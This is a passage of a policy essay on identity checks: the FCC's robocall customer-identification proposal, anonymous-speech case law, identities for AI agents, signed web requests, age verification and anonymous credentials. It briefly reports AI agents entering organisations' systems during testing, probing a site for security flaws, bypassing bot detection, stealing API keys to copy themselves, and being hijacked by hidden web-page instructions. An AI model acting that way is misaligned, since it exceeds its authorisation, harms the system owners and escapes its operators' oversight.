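### Five billion calls in three months

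CDT and EPIC test the proposal against the largest robocall operation the FCC had investigated. Its operators made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021, many of them selling car warranties, and the FCC fined them nearly $300 million in 2023. The operators used "a multitude of shell companies, aliases and fly-by-night phone providers". They also had valid-looking credentials and stolen identities, which CDT and EPIC think would probably have passed the proposed checks.

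Identifying ordinary mobile customers would have made no difference, because the operators placed their calls through internet phone companies. The extra checks for high-volume callers might have helped a little. The operators would have needed a plausible address and business for each new shell company, and an honest provider could have compared the stated purpose with the traffic, which averaged about 640 calls a second. But the operators might still have passed the checks, because a shell company can be properly registered and in good standing, and a stolen identity can match a public record.

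The checks would have been useless at a provider that took part in the scheme, and the new penalty might not have changed that. At $2,500 a call, the base penalty for five billion calls would be $12.5 trillion, while the actual fine was about six cents a call. A provider with few assets can pay neither and may reopen under another name. A per-call penalty is more likely to influence an established company that has something to lose.

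Cutting off the operation's phone providers worked much better than knowing who the callers were. Two of its leaders, Roy Cox Jr. and Aaron Michael Jones, led the operation despite court orders that already banned them from telemarketing. In July 2022 the FCC ordered phone companies to stop carrying the operation's traffic from eight named providers, and it later reported that car-warranty robocalls had fallen by 99 per cent.

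The proposal would also miss some scam calls from abroad. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has said that "a significant proportion, if not the majority" of illegal robocalls start overseas. The proposed checks apply only to the company where a call originates. If a foreign phone company passes a call to an American one, the American company's customer is the foreign company, and nobody in the United States would have to identify the caller. A foreign scammer who bought service directly from a US internet phone company would still have to provide identification.

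### Supporters' replies and a narrower rule

Consumer groups disagree with the digital-rights groups about how much identity checks would achieve. The National Consumer Law Center argues in its *Reply Comments* (2026), which Consumer Reports and three other groups joined, that checks would deter even some scammers who are willing to lie. Inventing identities costs money and risks further criminal charges, and a scammer's calls stop if the provider discovers the lie. This is plausible, but the centre does not estimate how many scammers would give up.

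The centre nevertheless wants to exempt people who buy prepaid service in shops. Cashiers may not check documents properly, and shops would have trouble sending the details to the phone company. Some might stop selling prepaid cards. A scammer could also pay someone else to buy the cards, as happens in countries with compulsory SIM registration. The centre would instead require checks on bulk purchases, because criminals use large numbers of cards to build SIM farms, equipment that makes calls through many mobile lines at once. In 2025 the US Secret Service seized about 100,000 cards from one such network. With an illustrative limit of ten cards per anonymous purchase, collecting that many would take 10,000 purchases.

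| Service or customer | FCC notice | National Consumer Law Center | CDT and EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid phone from a shop | Identity details, with questions about possible differences | No identification, but monitoring for unusual call volumes | No new checks |
| Prepaid SIM cards in bulk | Questions about extra measures | Identification above a set number | Checks on bulk buyers of numbers |
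| Mobile contract | Identity details | Identity details | No new checks for individuals |
| Internet phone service | Identity details | Identity details for every customer | Checks only on high-risk customers |
| Traditional landline | Identity details | No new checks | No new checks for low-volume individuals |
| High-volume caller | Identity details, purpose, IP address and business records | The same kinds of checks, plus expected call volumes and sample scripts | Stricter checks, with limits on keeping and sharing the data |

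The main disagreement between the consumer and digital-rights groups is therefore over ordinary contract and internet phone customers. The National Consumer Law Center argues that identifying internet phone customers would not deprive anyone of private communication, because these customers have broadband and can use apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. But those apps normally require a phone number to register and cannot call a shelter's landline, so the argument works only if people can still buy an anonymous prepaid phone.

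### Checking the phone companies

EFF and ACLU would rather the FCC finish introducing STIR/SHAKEN, a system for authenticating calls. The phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature and a rating of how confident it is about the caller and the number, and the receiving company checks the signature. Fewer than half of US phone companies have fully adopted the system. It helps defend against spoofing, but companies still need to check their customers, because a company can give the highest rating only if it knows its customer. Lingo, for example, used the system and still vouched for spoofed calls.

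In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to look more closely at the companies that send them calls, and tightening the standards for rating calls, according to Mondaq's *FCC proposes significant expansion of know your upstream provider and STIR/SHAKEN requirements*. CDT and EPIC think most of the solution lies in checks on phone companies. Regulators would need to have thousands of companies checked instead of hundreds of millions of people, and the five-billion-call case suggests that this would work better. Scammers can set up sham phone companies, but other companies can refuse their calls once they recognise the sham.

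The FCC has moved faster to regulate phone providers than to require customer identification. In December 2025 it required all internet phone companies with direct access to US phone numbers to certify that they comply with robocall, public-safety and national-security rules. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecommunications companies from having that access (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). It has also proposed a public scorecard showing how well phone companies fight illegal calls (Revell, 2026, *FCC proposes Robocall Scorecard to rate how well providers protect consumers*).

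Comments on the identification proposal closed on 27 July. Sixteen groups were still campaigning against it in August, according to Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’ Is Really About Dramatically Undermining* (2026). As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the FCC has adopted or dropped the proposal.

### Whether the Constitution protects an anonymous phone

EFF and ACLU argue that anonymous calls let people organise politically or seek help without fear, but their comments do not cite the Supreme Court's main decisions on anonymous speech. In the first, Talley v. California (1960), the Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people who had produced and distributed it. The leaflets in the case urged a boycott over job discrimination, and the Court reasoned that fear of reprisals might stop people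 from criticising those in power.

In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Supreme Court considered a $100 fine that Ohio had imposed on Margaret McIntyre for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Ohio argued that its ban on anonymous campaign literature helped prevent fraud and libel. The Court replied that the ban also covered truthful leaflets, and that a restriction on political speech had to be narrowly tailored to an overriding public interest.

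Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton (2002) is closer to the phone proposal because it concerned a rule that made people register before they spoke. An Ohio village required people to register with the mayor's office before going door to door to promote a cause. Jehovah's Witnesses challenged the rule and won 8–1. The Court observed that criminals could register under false names because the village did not verify names. It also suggested that a rule limited to commercial visits and requests for money might have been better suited to preventing fraud.

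None of these cases decides whether the government can require identification from someone buying phone service. McIntyre had to put her name on her message, whereas under the FCC's proposal a caller could still withhold their name from the person they called. The Stratton rule singled out people promoting a cause, while the FCC's would apply to customers regardless of what they discussed. Courts usually apply a more lenient test to rules that do not depend on what people say. In its 2025 Paxton ruling, the Supreme Court also applied that test to a content-based law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, because the law burdened adults' protected speech only incidentally. Under that test, a rule still must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

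Opponents could also rely on Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021). California required charities to give the state the names of their major donors, which it said it would keep confidential and use to investigate fraud. The Court struck down the requirement because California collected names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to start an investigation. That case was about freedom of association, but a universal phone rule would have a similar weakness, since it would collect the names of millions of people who will never make a robocall.

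A rule limited to high-volume callers would probably survive a free-speech challenge, because it would target the accounts most likely to make illegal robocalls and still let individuals buy a phone anonymously. Requiring identification for every prepaid phone would be much harder to defend. The FCC would have to show that checking bulk buyers and phone companies was not enough, and its notice does not yet contain the evidence.

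## Proposals to identify the people and AI agents behind internet traffic

The FCC's plan would attach a name to a phone number. A more far-reaching idea is to require every person, device and program that connects to the internet to have an identity traceable to someone who can be held accountable. No government or prominent expert appears to have published a detailed plan for such universal identification since the attacks of October 2026. Several commentators predicted a more closed internet but did not recommend one. The people designing new identity systems mostly want to identify AI agents, and they started before the attacks.

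### Older calls for universal identification

Eugene Kaspersky, a founder of the security company Kaspersky, said in a 2009 interview with the technology site ZDNet Asia that everyone should have an internet passport, that an internet police force should enforce the rules, and that countries refusing to take part should lose their connection. According to Scientific American, some law-enforcement experts wanted engineers to redesign the internet so that every packet, the small unit in which data travels, carried the identity of its source. They hoped to deter offenders by making it possible to punish them.

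The security technologist Bruce Schneier rejected plans for universal identification on the internet in *Anonymity and the Internet* (2010). He argued that one person could defeat them by setting up a server that forwards other people's traffic without revealing who sent it. He expected such plans to cost billions and barely improve security, because skilled users would get around them. Ordinary users would still be identified, including dissidents in countries such as Iran and China who depend on anonymity.

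### Proposals and predictions since October 2026

After the October attacks, the writer and developer Matt Webb argued in *Bunkering down* (2026) that every country needs its own national firewall. This proposal would not identify anyone, because a firewall can block traffic by its origin or content. Webb feared that AI agents would soon copy themselves from server to server, stealing API keys to pay for the models they run on, and wanted barriers that could contain an outbreak. But Webb doubted that the barriers would hold, because OpenAI had found agents looking for ways to communicate between computers with no network connection.

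Dion Hinchcliffe, chief research officer at the analysis firm Frontier, considered and rejected universal identification in *Black October Broke the Internet's Social Contract* (2026). Hinchcliffe compared it to posting a guard at the end of every street, which might protect the houses but destroy the neighbourhood. Hinchcliffe would keep "the right to find an address and knock" but stop assuming that strangers who do so may reach internal systems. For example, a company could leave its website open to everyone but restrict its administration pages to approved staff.

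Other writers made forecasts about the internet, none of which included a proposal that users should have to show identification. Azhar (2026), in *The internet's Wuhan moment*, expected the internet to become "safer, and less open". Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, asked "Internet lockdowns in a couple of months?" in a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *The Hackening*. Smith (2026), in *The internet breaks*, collected gloomier views, including a warning from Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI that the internet might temporarily cease to exist in its current form.

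Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, listed more ordinary practical measures, which were closing exposed services, replacing leaked passwords and keys, patching known flaws and limiting access. The agents in the article had used stolen logins, which would identify them as the logins' owners.

### Why a network address does not name a person

An internet provider can identify the subscriber to a line but not the person using it, because a home router replaces the private addresses of the phones and laptops connected to it with one public address. The router rarely keeps a lasting record of which device made each connection.

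A VPN company that keeps logs may be able to match a connection to a customer. Tor, a free network run by volunteers, is designed so that no single operator can do this. The user's software wraps each message in layers of encryption and sends it through three relays. The first relay has the user's address but not the destination, the last has the destination but not the user's address, and the middle one has neither. The website receives only the last relay's address, and the volunteer who runs that relay has no customer record to hand over.

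Tracing every packet to the computer that sent it would still lead investigators to many innocent owners, Schneier argues in a passage reproduced in Techdirt's *You Can't Get Rid Of Anonymity Online, Even If You Wanted To*. Attackers already send spam and floods of junk traffic from other people's hacked machines. Identifying the person who directed the traffic would require organisations that issue internet credentials based on some other form of identification.

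Those organisations would hold records on every user. Simpson (2026), in *The internet is on fire*, objected on these grounds to plans for compulsory identification on many online services, noting that New Zealand's Defence Force had just confirmed that one of its databases had been compromised. Under a universal system, people could not avoid an identity provider that failed to protect their records, although one breach does not show that every provider will fail.

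### Italy's rule for internet cafés and public Wi-Fi

Italy tried a smaller-scale form of compulsory identification at the point of connection. On 27 July 2005, twenty days after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, the Italian government issued an anti-terrorism decree named after Interior Minister Giuseppe Pisanu. Internet café operators needed a police licence. They had to record details from customers' identity documents before letting them use Wi-Fi or an unsupervised terminal. They also had to log when people connected, but not the content of their messages.

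Some operators met the identification duty by texting an access code to the customer's mobile, since Italian phone companies had already identified their subscribers. This was quicker than copying passports, but anyone with a borrowed phone or a SIM in another person's name could pass the check. Critics blamed the decree for Italy's shortage of free Wi-Fi, because a bar owner who wanted to offer it had to take on legal duties.

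The government extended the rule several times and then repealed the identification duty at the end of 2010. Pietro Grasso, Italy's chief anti-mafia prosecutor, had warned that open access would make online offenders much harder to find. In 2013 parliament passed a law confirming that businesses need not identify people who use their public Wi-Fi. No published study appears to show how many cases the records helped to solve, so there is little evidence for either Grasso's warning or the critics' view that the rule was useless.

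### The McFadden ruling on Wi-Fi passwords

The EU Court of Justice considered a narrower kind of identification in McFadden v. Sony Music, decided on 15 September 2016. Tobias McFadden ran a lighting and sound business near Munich and left its Wi-Fi open, partly to attract customers. In 2010 someone used the network to offer music for download without Sony's permission.

The court held that McFadden did not owe damages for what a user had done, as long as the business merely carried the traffic. But a copyright holder could ask a national court to order the operator to prevent further infringements. The judges ruled out monitoring everything users sent, which EU law forbids, and shutting down the connection, which they found would go too far. They accepted requiring a password if users had to reveal their identity to get it and so could not act anonymously.

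The ruling concerns an order against one operator after an infringement, so it does not require every café in Europe to identify its customers. Italy's decree, by contrast, applied to all operators in advance. The judges also did not explain how a shopkeeper should check a name or how long to keep it. If a café gave the same password to 40 people in an afternoon and one of them shared a film illegally, the café would have 40 names but could not tell who did it unless it also issued separate logins and kept connection records.

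In 2017, Germany limited the ruling's effect by changing its law so that authorities could not force Wi-Fi operators to register users or require a password. Copyright holders could instead ask an operator to block access to particular material.

### Giving identities to AI agents

An alternative is to identify AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online for somebody) but not people. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up, for example, which system it was, whether it had a safety certificate and what incidents it had been involved in. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most justified for agents that spend money or contact people.

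Chan and another group of colleagues developed the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They distinguished an agent's ID from "identity binding", which connects the agent or its actions to a legally responsible person or company. For example, a hotel could see that a booking agent is certified, while the company running the agent keeps the customer's name and releases it only under a court order. The privacy of such a system would depend mostly on what records that company keeps and who could demand them.

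Some governments and engineers are working to give AI agents their own identities. Estonia said in June 2026 that it would give agents personal ID numbers. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the aim is to let people use an agent without handing over their entire digital identity. Estonians use that identity to log in to public services and sign documents, so an agent that held it could do far more than a single task. In July, Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, joined a project to build a lasting identity layer for agents. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes the project's purpose as identifying who is behind agents on the web.

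Knowing who runs an agent would not settle who must pay for the damage it does. City Zero adds in *An AI Identity Card Is Not About Identity. It's About Accountability* that somebody has to decide who receives an agent identity and who loses it. If a single authority could cancel an agent's credential, it could shut down a business that relied on the agent, so the operator would need a way to appeal.

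### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth, a technical standard that engineers began drafting in 2025, lets websites verify who operates an automated visitor. Without it, websites rely on the name a program sends, which anyone can copy, or on its network address, which may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

Suppose a travel company, Fernway, runs an agent that looks up train times. Fernway first creates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key, at a standard location on its website. When a customer asks about trains to Lyon, the agent prepares a request to a railway's site. Fernway's software writes a short text and uses the private key to compute a signature from it.

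| Item in the signed text | How the railway uses it |
|---|---|
| The railway's domain name | To check that Fernway meant the request for this site |
| The address of Fernway's public keys | To find the key |
| The key's fingerprint | To choose the right key from the list |
| Creation and expiry times | To reject an old request |
| A random number (optional) | To reject a second copy of the same request |
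| A label for Web Bot Auth | To check that Fernway made the signature for this purpose |

The agent sends the signature with its request. The railway fetches Fernway's public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and rebuilds the signed text from the request. If someone has changed the domain name or the expiry time, the signature will not match. A match shows that somebody with Fernway's private key recently signed a request to this site. The railway can then allow, slow or refuse the request.

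The railway does not learn the customer's name. If the agent misbehaves, the railway can complain to Fernway, whose logs may show which customer gave the instruction. The standard does not require anyone to verify the operator's legal name either. The operator proves only that it controls a website, and a person can register a domain name with false details, so the signature gives the operator a lasting pseudonym.

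At a minimum, the signature covers the site's name but not the particular page or the contents of a form, though the operator can choose to include them. Ordinary web encryption protects those parts in transit.

### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the day of the PHP fixes, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets software use AI models from many companies through one interface. Hinchcliffe reports that version 1.107.0 appeared in the official channels for Python packages and for containers (ready-to-run software bundles). Seven malicious Python files were available for 104 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC.

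The release had a valid signature. According to Hinchcliffe's summary of the company's review, the attackers used a developer's stolen credentials to send their code through the normal release process, which signed it. A user who checked the signature could confirm that the release came from LiteLLM's own system, but not that its developers had meant to publish the code or that the code was safe to run.

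The thief took over a genuine developer's trusted account, so checking the developer's passport beforehand would not have helped. Requiring a second person to approve each release with separate credentials might have stopped the thief. Users could also have protected themselves by waiting a day before installing new versions, but the same delay would have left a PHP server exposed to PHP2Shell.

Fernway faces the same risk. A thief who copied its private key could send requests that every website would accept as Fernway's until the company withdrew the key and websites discarded their saved copies. An attacker without the key could trick the agent into doing something harmful by hiding instructions in a web page, and Fernway's software would sign the resulting requests as usual.

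### Agents that do not sign

Agent identities are most useful when an honest company's agent does something its operator did not intend. In early October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have entered their systems during testing, according to Sabin. In another case, an agent looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s ran into obstacles and began testing for security flaws. If the agent's requests had been signed, the site could have known at once which company to call. But some of the agents Sabin describes had bypassed bot detection, so a company would have to add the signature at a gateway that its agents could not avoid or alter.

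Criminals have no reason to sign their requests. A website could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, but it would first have to recognise that traffic as automated. Azhar cites Microsoft's account of a Chinese group whose agents made 2,900 login attempts a minute across more than 2,250 organisations. That averages little more than one attempt a minute at each organisation, which a large company could mistake for employees mistyping their passwords.

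If unsigned agents can pass as people, a website that wants to exclude them has to ask people for proof as well, which supporters of agent identities hoped to avoid. A site can limit these checks by requiring proof only for risky actions, such as logging in or sending money, and leaving its public pages open.

### Gatekeepers and small developers

Cloudflare handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, promotes Web Bot Auth and keeps its own list of recognised bots. Its recognition could therefore matter more to an agent's developer than that of any single site. Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025) warns that controls aimed at AI companies will concentrate power in a few large firms. Masnick was writing about Cloudflare's plan to charge AI companies for reading websites. He thought that companies that run such tollbooths often become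 corrupt, though he trusted Cloudflare more than most.

Masnick also objects that fetching one page because a person asked for it is different from collecting pages in bulk. Cloudflare had set up new websites with instructions for all bots to stay away, then asked the AI search service Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. Cloudflare presented this as evidence of secret crawling. Masnick replied that a person's question had prompted the visit, and that blocking such visits would also break tools like the one Masnick uses to check articles against their sources. A signature would not resolve this dispute, because it identifies the operator but not the reason for the visit. It would also make a tool like Masnick's easier to block.

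A student with a domain name can create a key for free and sign requests from any computer, and websites can check the signatures without involving Cloudflare. Signing might help small developers, who often share network addresses with strangers and get blocked for what those strangers do. But these developers would be excluded if websites admitted only agents from a short list of well-known companies. A website could instead let an unfamiliar signed agent make a few requests an hour and raise the limit if it behaves well, so the student could get access without a passport or a contract.

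## Age checks and credentials that do not reveal a name

Many websites already have to ask visitors for proof of age. By January 2026, 25 US states had active age-check laws for pornographic sites, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and 16 states explicitly call for a government identity document. Britain has required similar checks since July 2025. Although the laws are meant to protect children, not to catch attackers, they are the largest current test of how people in democracies react when a website asks for a document. They have also given engineers a reason to build proofs of age that leave out the name.

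### The Texas law before the Supreme Court

Texas's H.B. 1181, passed in 2023, applies to commercial websites if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors, which roughly means obscene for a child but within an adult's rights to see. These sites must check that visitors are at least 18, using a government document or "transactional data", such as mortgage or employment records that a child would not normally have. Sites that break the law can be fined up to $10,000 a day, according to *Screening Speech* (Easley, 2026).

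The pornography industry sued and lost, six votes to three, in the US Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The justices mainly disagreed about how strong a justification the state needed for its law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains the three possible tests. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that its law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Under rational-basis review, a law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. Intermediate scrutiny falls between them and forbids a law to burden substantially more speech than necessary. The trial court had applied strict scrutiny and the appeals court rational-basis review, but the Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny.

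Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that states may keep children away from material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes asking for proof of age, as shops do. He reasoned that the law burdened adults' rights only incidentally, because they could still see the material after proving their age, and that adults "have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". The Court had struck down or blocked two earlier federal laws on sexual material online, but the majority read those laws as effectively banning the material for adults too. The majority also feared that strict scrutiny would endanger ordinary age checks in shops. Under intermediate scrutiny, Texas did not have to show that its law would work better than filtering software installed by parents.

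Justice Elena Kagan, joined by two colleagues, argued in dissent that the law singled out speech by its content and that the Court had applied strict scrutiny to such laws four times before. She thought Texas might well pass that test, but wanted the state to prove that it had no less restrictive option. She also pointed out that a cashier glances at a card and hands it back, whereas a website may end up with a record of the visitor's identity and viewing habits, which it could sell or lose to hackers. The majority's comparison with shops is weakest here, and it would be much stronger if the website never learned who the visitor was.

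The ruling may not reach far beyond pornography. Obscenity is the only kind of speech for which the Court has let legislatures set different limits for adults and children, and in 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. But the Congressional Research Service notes that courts reading the ruling broadly might also apply the intermediate test to laws aimed at other unprotected speech, such as fraud. A government could try that argument to defend an identity check meant to prevent online scams.

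### What people did when the checks began

Some users of pornographic sites moved to sites that ignored the laws requiring age checks. David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in states that had adopted the checks with a weighted combination of states that had not. Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub had fallen by 51 per cent. Searches for XVideos, a large rival that did not comply, had risen by 48 per cent, and searches for VPNs by 24 per cent. Searches are a rough guide to visits, and these figures do not separate children from adults. Pornhub usually responds to these laws by blocking access from the whole state. By February 2026 it was unavailable in 23 states, according to a news report cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026).

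Pornhub's owner, Aylo, said in October 2025 that the site's British traffic had fallen by 77 per cent since the checks began. The regulator Ofcom estimated that the number of people using VPN apps each day rose from about 650,000 to more than 1.4 million in August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Someone in London who connects through a VPN server in Amsterdam appears to the website to be in the Netherlands, so Aylo's figure overstates the loss of British visitors. Aylo also has a reason to emphasise the loss, because it wants governments to require age checks on phones and computers instead of on websites.

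*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult sites and found that almost none detected VPNs, which people can use to get around age checks. Australia bars under-16s from social media but has had trouble enforcing the ban even when users don't have VPNs. Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) describes a trial in which platforms did not ask for proof of age from any of 50 test accounts whose users claimed to be 16.

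These results suggest that website checks would probably not work well against attackers. A teenager can avoid most of the checks by installing an app, which takes a few minutes, and many attackers already hide their network addresses.

### The identity photos held for Discord

In September 2025, attackers obtained photos of identity documents that users of the chat service Discord had submitted to prove their age. Discord said about 70,000 people were affected. The attackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million photos, according to Proton, which sells privacy software. Discord disputed that figure, and nobody has published evidence that settles it.

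Fortune (2026) reported that Discord blamed its customer-support contractor, 5CA, and said the breach affected only people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams. 5CA denied that it had handled identity documents for Discord or that hackers had entered its systems, though it acknowledged that human error might have played a part. Users can't judge how safe a document is if the companies disagree about who held it. Documents can also build up easily in support requests. A service can design its main age check to delete everything, then ask anyone who fails it to send a passport photo to a support worker.

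Discord later ran a small trial with the verification company Persona in which data could be stored for up to seven days. If users send documents at a steady rate, a thief who breaks into such a system gets about a fiftieth as many as from one that stores them for a year. A system that never gives the website a document would avoid this risk.

### How an anonymous credential works

An anonymous credential is a cryptographic proof of one fact about its holder that does not reveal who the holder is. Suppose a woman wants to prove to a website that she is over 18. She first shows her identity card to an issuer, such as her bank, which checks her birth date and signs a token that means "over 18". She gives the token to the website, which can check the signature with the issuer's public key without needing to contact the issuer.

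If the issuer signed a token and kept a copy, it could later compare that copy with the website's records and learn that the user had visited. The cryptographer David Chaum solved this problem in the 1980s with the blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a token without seeing it. The example below uses small numbers, and each step keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it.

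| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a random token | Her phone | None | 5 |
| Hide it with a random number, 2 | Her phone | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 |
| Sign the hidden token | Issuer | 7⁷ = 823,543 | 28 |
| Remove the random number | Her phone | 28 ÷ 2 | 14 |
| Check the signature | Website | 14³ = 2,744 | 5 |

The issuer sees only 7 and 28, and the website sees only 5 and 14. They cannot match their records even if they compare them, because the 7 could equally have come from the token 13 hidden with the number 4 (13 × 4³ is 832, which also leaves 7 when divided by 33). Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret power. The website keeps a list of used tokens so that she cannot use one twice.

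A zero-knowledge proof lets a user show many websites that she is over 18 with the same credential. Her phone keeps the signed credential and produces a new proof for each website. The proof shows that she holds a valid signature on a birth date more than 18 years ago, without revealing the signature or the date. Two proofs from the same credential look unrelated, so websites can't use them to recognise her.

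With either method, a website still receives a user's network address unless she uses a tool such as Tor, and logging in identifies her account to the site.

### One credential per person

An adult can prove her age a thousand times, so a proof of age does not stop her from opening a thousand accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that would prevent this while proving only that the holder is a real person. The paper, led by two researchers from OpenAI and one from Microsoft, argues that AI will soon make fake users too convincing and too cheap for websites to filter out with puzzles or selfies.

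Their definition requires an issuer to give each person at most one credential and to take steps against theft and transfer, such as making holders verify themselves again periodically. It also requires that holders can use a different pseudonym on each service, without the issuer or the services being able to link those pseudonyms, even by working together.

One way to meet both requirements is to store a secret number on the holder's phone. When she joins a forum, the phone combines the secret with the forum's name in a one-way calculation, which is practically impossible to reverse. The result is her pseudonym there. The phone adds a zero-knowledge proof that the secret belongs to someone the issuer has enrolled. If she tries to open a second account, the calculation gives the same pseudonym and the forum rejects it. On a dating site, the calculation gives a different pseudonym.

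The limit applies to each issuer, so if a forum accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, a person eligible for all three can open three accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because having several issuers prevents any one of them from controlling access to the internet. Three accounts per person is still a tight limit for a website trying to stop a network of 10,000 fake accounts.

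### What exists at the end of 2026

The most ambitious public project is the European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app for storing official documents and proving facts from them. Every member state must offer one by 24 December 2026. By mid-September only three of the 27 had done so, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). A Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) said practically no country would meet the deadline.

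The wallet will not provide the anonymity that Adler and colleagues describe, at least at first. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, explains that when a wallet presents its identity credential in the ordinary way, websites can recognise the credential if they see it again. If the issuer provides many copies and the wallet uses each only once, websites cannot link visits on their own, but an issuer that cooperates with a website can still identify the holder. Websites must also register with the authorities before they may request the credential. Porcelli proposes placing a registered intermediary between the wallet and the websites to check that someone holds the credential and then hand out blind-signed tokens.

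According to *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026), the wallet rules also do not specify how to prove that credentials belong to the same person when a website asks for several at once. A 16-year-old might combine his own concert ticket with his older sister's proof of age. Putting a common identifier in all of a person's credentials would fix this, but it would also let websites track that person.

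The EU's separate age-check app is further along, with seven countries piloting it. In April 2026, the European Commission urged member states to make such checks available by the end of the year. A bank, post office or other approved issuer checks a person's age once and sends the app a batch of signed, single-use proofs. The issuer is not told where the proofs are used, according to the EU Age Verification Solution's *Threat Model*.

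The European Commission's *Commission sets out a common approach for EU-wide Age Verification technologies* (2026) overstates the protection when it promises "full anonymity". The issuer has seen every proof it signed, so it could identify a visitor if the website gave it a copy. Zero-knowledge proofs would prevent this, but EDRi's *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* notes that the specification only recommends them. In August, Daly Barnett of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote in Techdirt's *Zero Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (2026) that they worked only in a demonstration version of the app. Barnett also claims that issuers could track every use of a credential. Zero-knowledge proofs do not themselves make this possible, because a website can check them without contacting the issuer, but the concern is fair for systems that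 leave them switched off.

Researchers found security flaws in the app within hours of its launch. The Commission says it has fixed them, but Biometric Update reports that Germany does not plan to offer the app and that Ireland, France and Poland prefer their own software.

World ID comes closest to a working personhood credential. World, a private project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, photographs people's irises with a special device to check that they have not enrolled before. A holder then uses a zero-knowledge proof and a separate pseudonym for each service. Porcelli reports that, by World's own count, about 18 million people have enrolled. The company has to compare each newcomer with all of them. This is one reason to use irises, which are much more distinctive than faces and so cause fewer false matches. But people cannot replace their irises if the data leaks,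 and a single operator decides who can enrol.

### Limits and bans without names

A personhood credential would be most useful to an AI company against people who open accounts in bulk. Some do it to get repeated free trials, and others to spread a suspicious project over many accounts so that no single account looks alarming. A company can already demand a phone number or a passport, but with a credential it could limit each person to one account without storing a document that could be stolen.

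Such a credential could also make a ban last. The company would keep the banned user's pseudonym on a list, and the credential would produce the same pseudonym if the user tried to return. OpenAI already allows each person to verify only one account or organisation, but it checks a government document to do so. A credential could enforce the same limit without revealing a name.

How long a ban can last depends on the design of the credential. The tokens in Porcelli's basic proposal carry no pseudonym, so a website could not recognise someone it had banned. Porcelli suggests that a later version could give each visitor a pseudonym that changes after a fixed period. A yearly change would limit the history a website can collect about one person, but it would also cancel every ban once a year. A holder who loses a phone would also escape every ban if the issuer replaced the lost secret with a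 new one, because the new secret would produce new pseudonyms. If the issuer instead keeps a backup of the old secret, it may be able to work out the holder's pseudonyms.

None of this helps much against an attack like exploit_agent. Its operators could have run their models locally, and the machines they attacked did not require a credential. Even if they had used an AI company's service under a valid personhood credential, the company could have closed the account, but nobody could have traced the credential beyond a pseudonym. To identify the operators, investigators would have had to rely on payment records, network addresses or mistakes in the code.

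### Whether to build in a way to unmask the holder

It is technically possible to hide a user's name from websites and still let a court recover it. When the user signs up, her phone encrypts her identity number so that only a particular key can decrypt it. The phone then adds a zero-knowledge proof that this is the number the issuer checked, which stops her from submitting a false one. The website stores the encrypted number but can't read it. Designers can split the key between, for example, a court, a privacy regulator and an independent body, so that all three must agree before anyone learns the name.

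Adler and colleagues oppose this kind of traceability, because their definition requires that the issuer be unable to trace what holders do. They worry that websites overwhelmed by AI-generated accounts will otherwise turn to systems that link a person's legal identity to everything they do online. Porcelli wants the same protection against the state. Investigators generally want names, and the Indian cybersecurity agency and the US phone regulator have both sought ordinary customer records, which are easier to search than sealed ones. China's network certificate is a compromise that favours the state, since a website may see no name but the platform under the police ministry can identify the holder.

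The case for a sealed name is strongest for serious crimes. Without one, the worst penalty the credential allows is a ban, which matters little to someone who has extorted millions from a hospital. But a sealed name puts every user at risk, including those who joined when the key holders were trustworthy. A later government could replace the judges and regulators, then unmask people for old posts. A thief who obtained all the parts of the key could also unmask users. And the name might belong to someone who sold or lent the credential to the offender.

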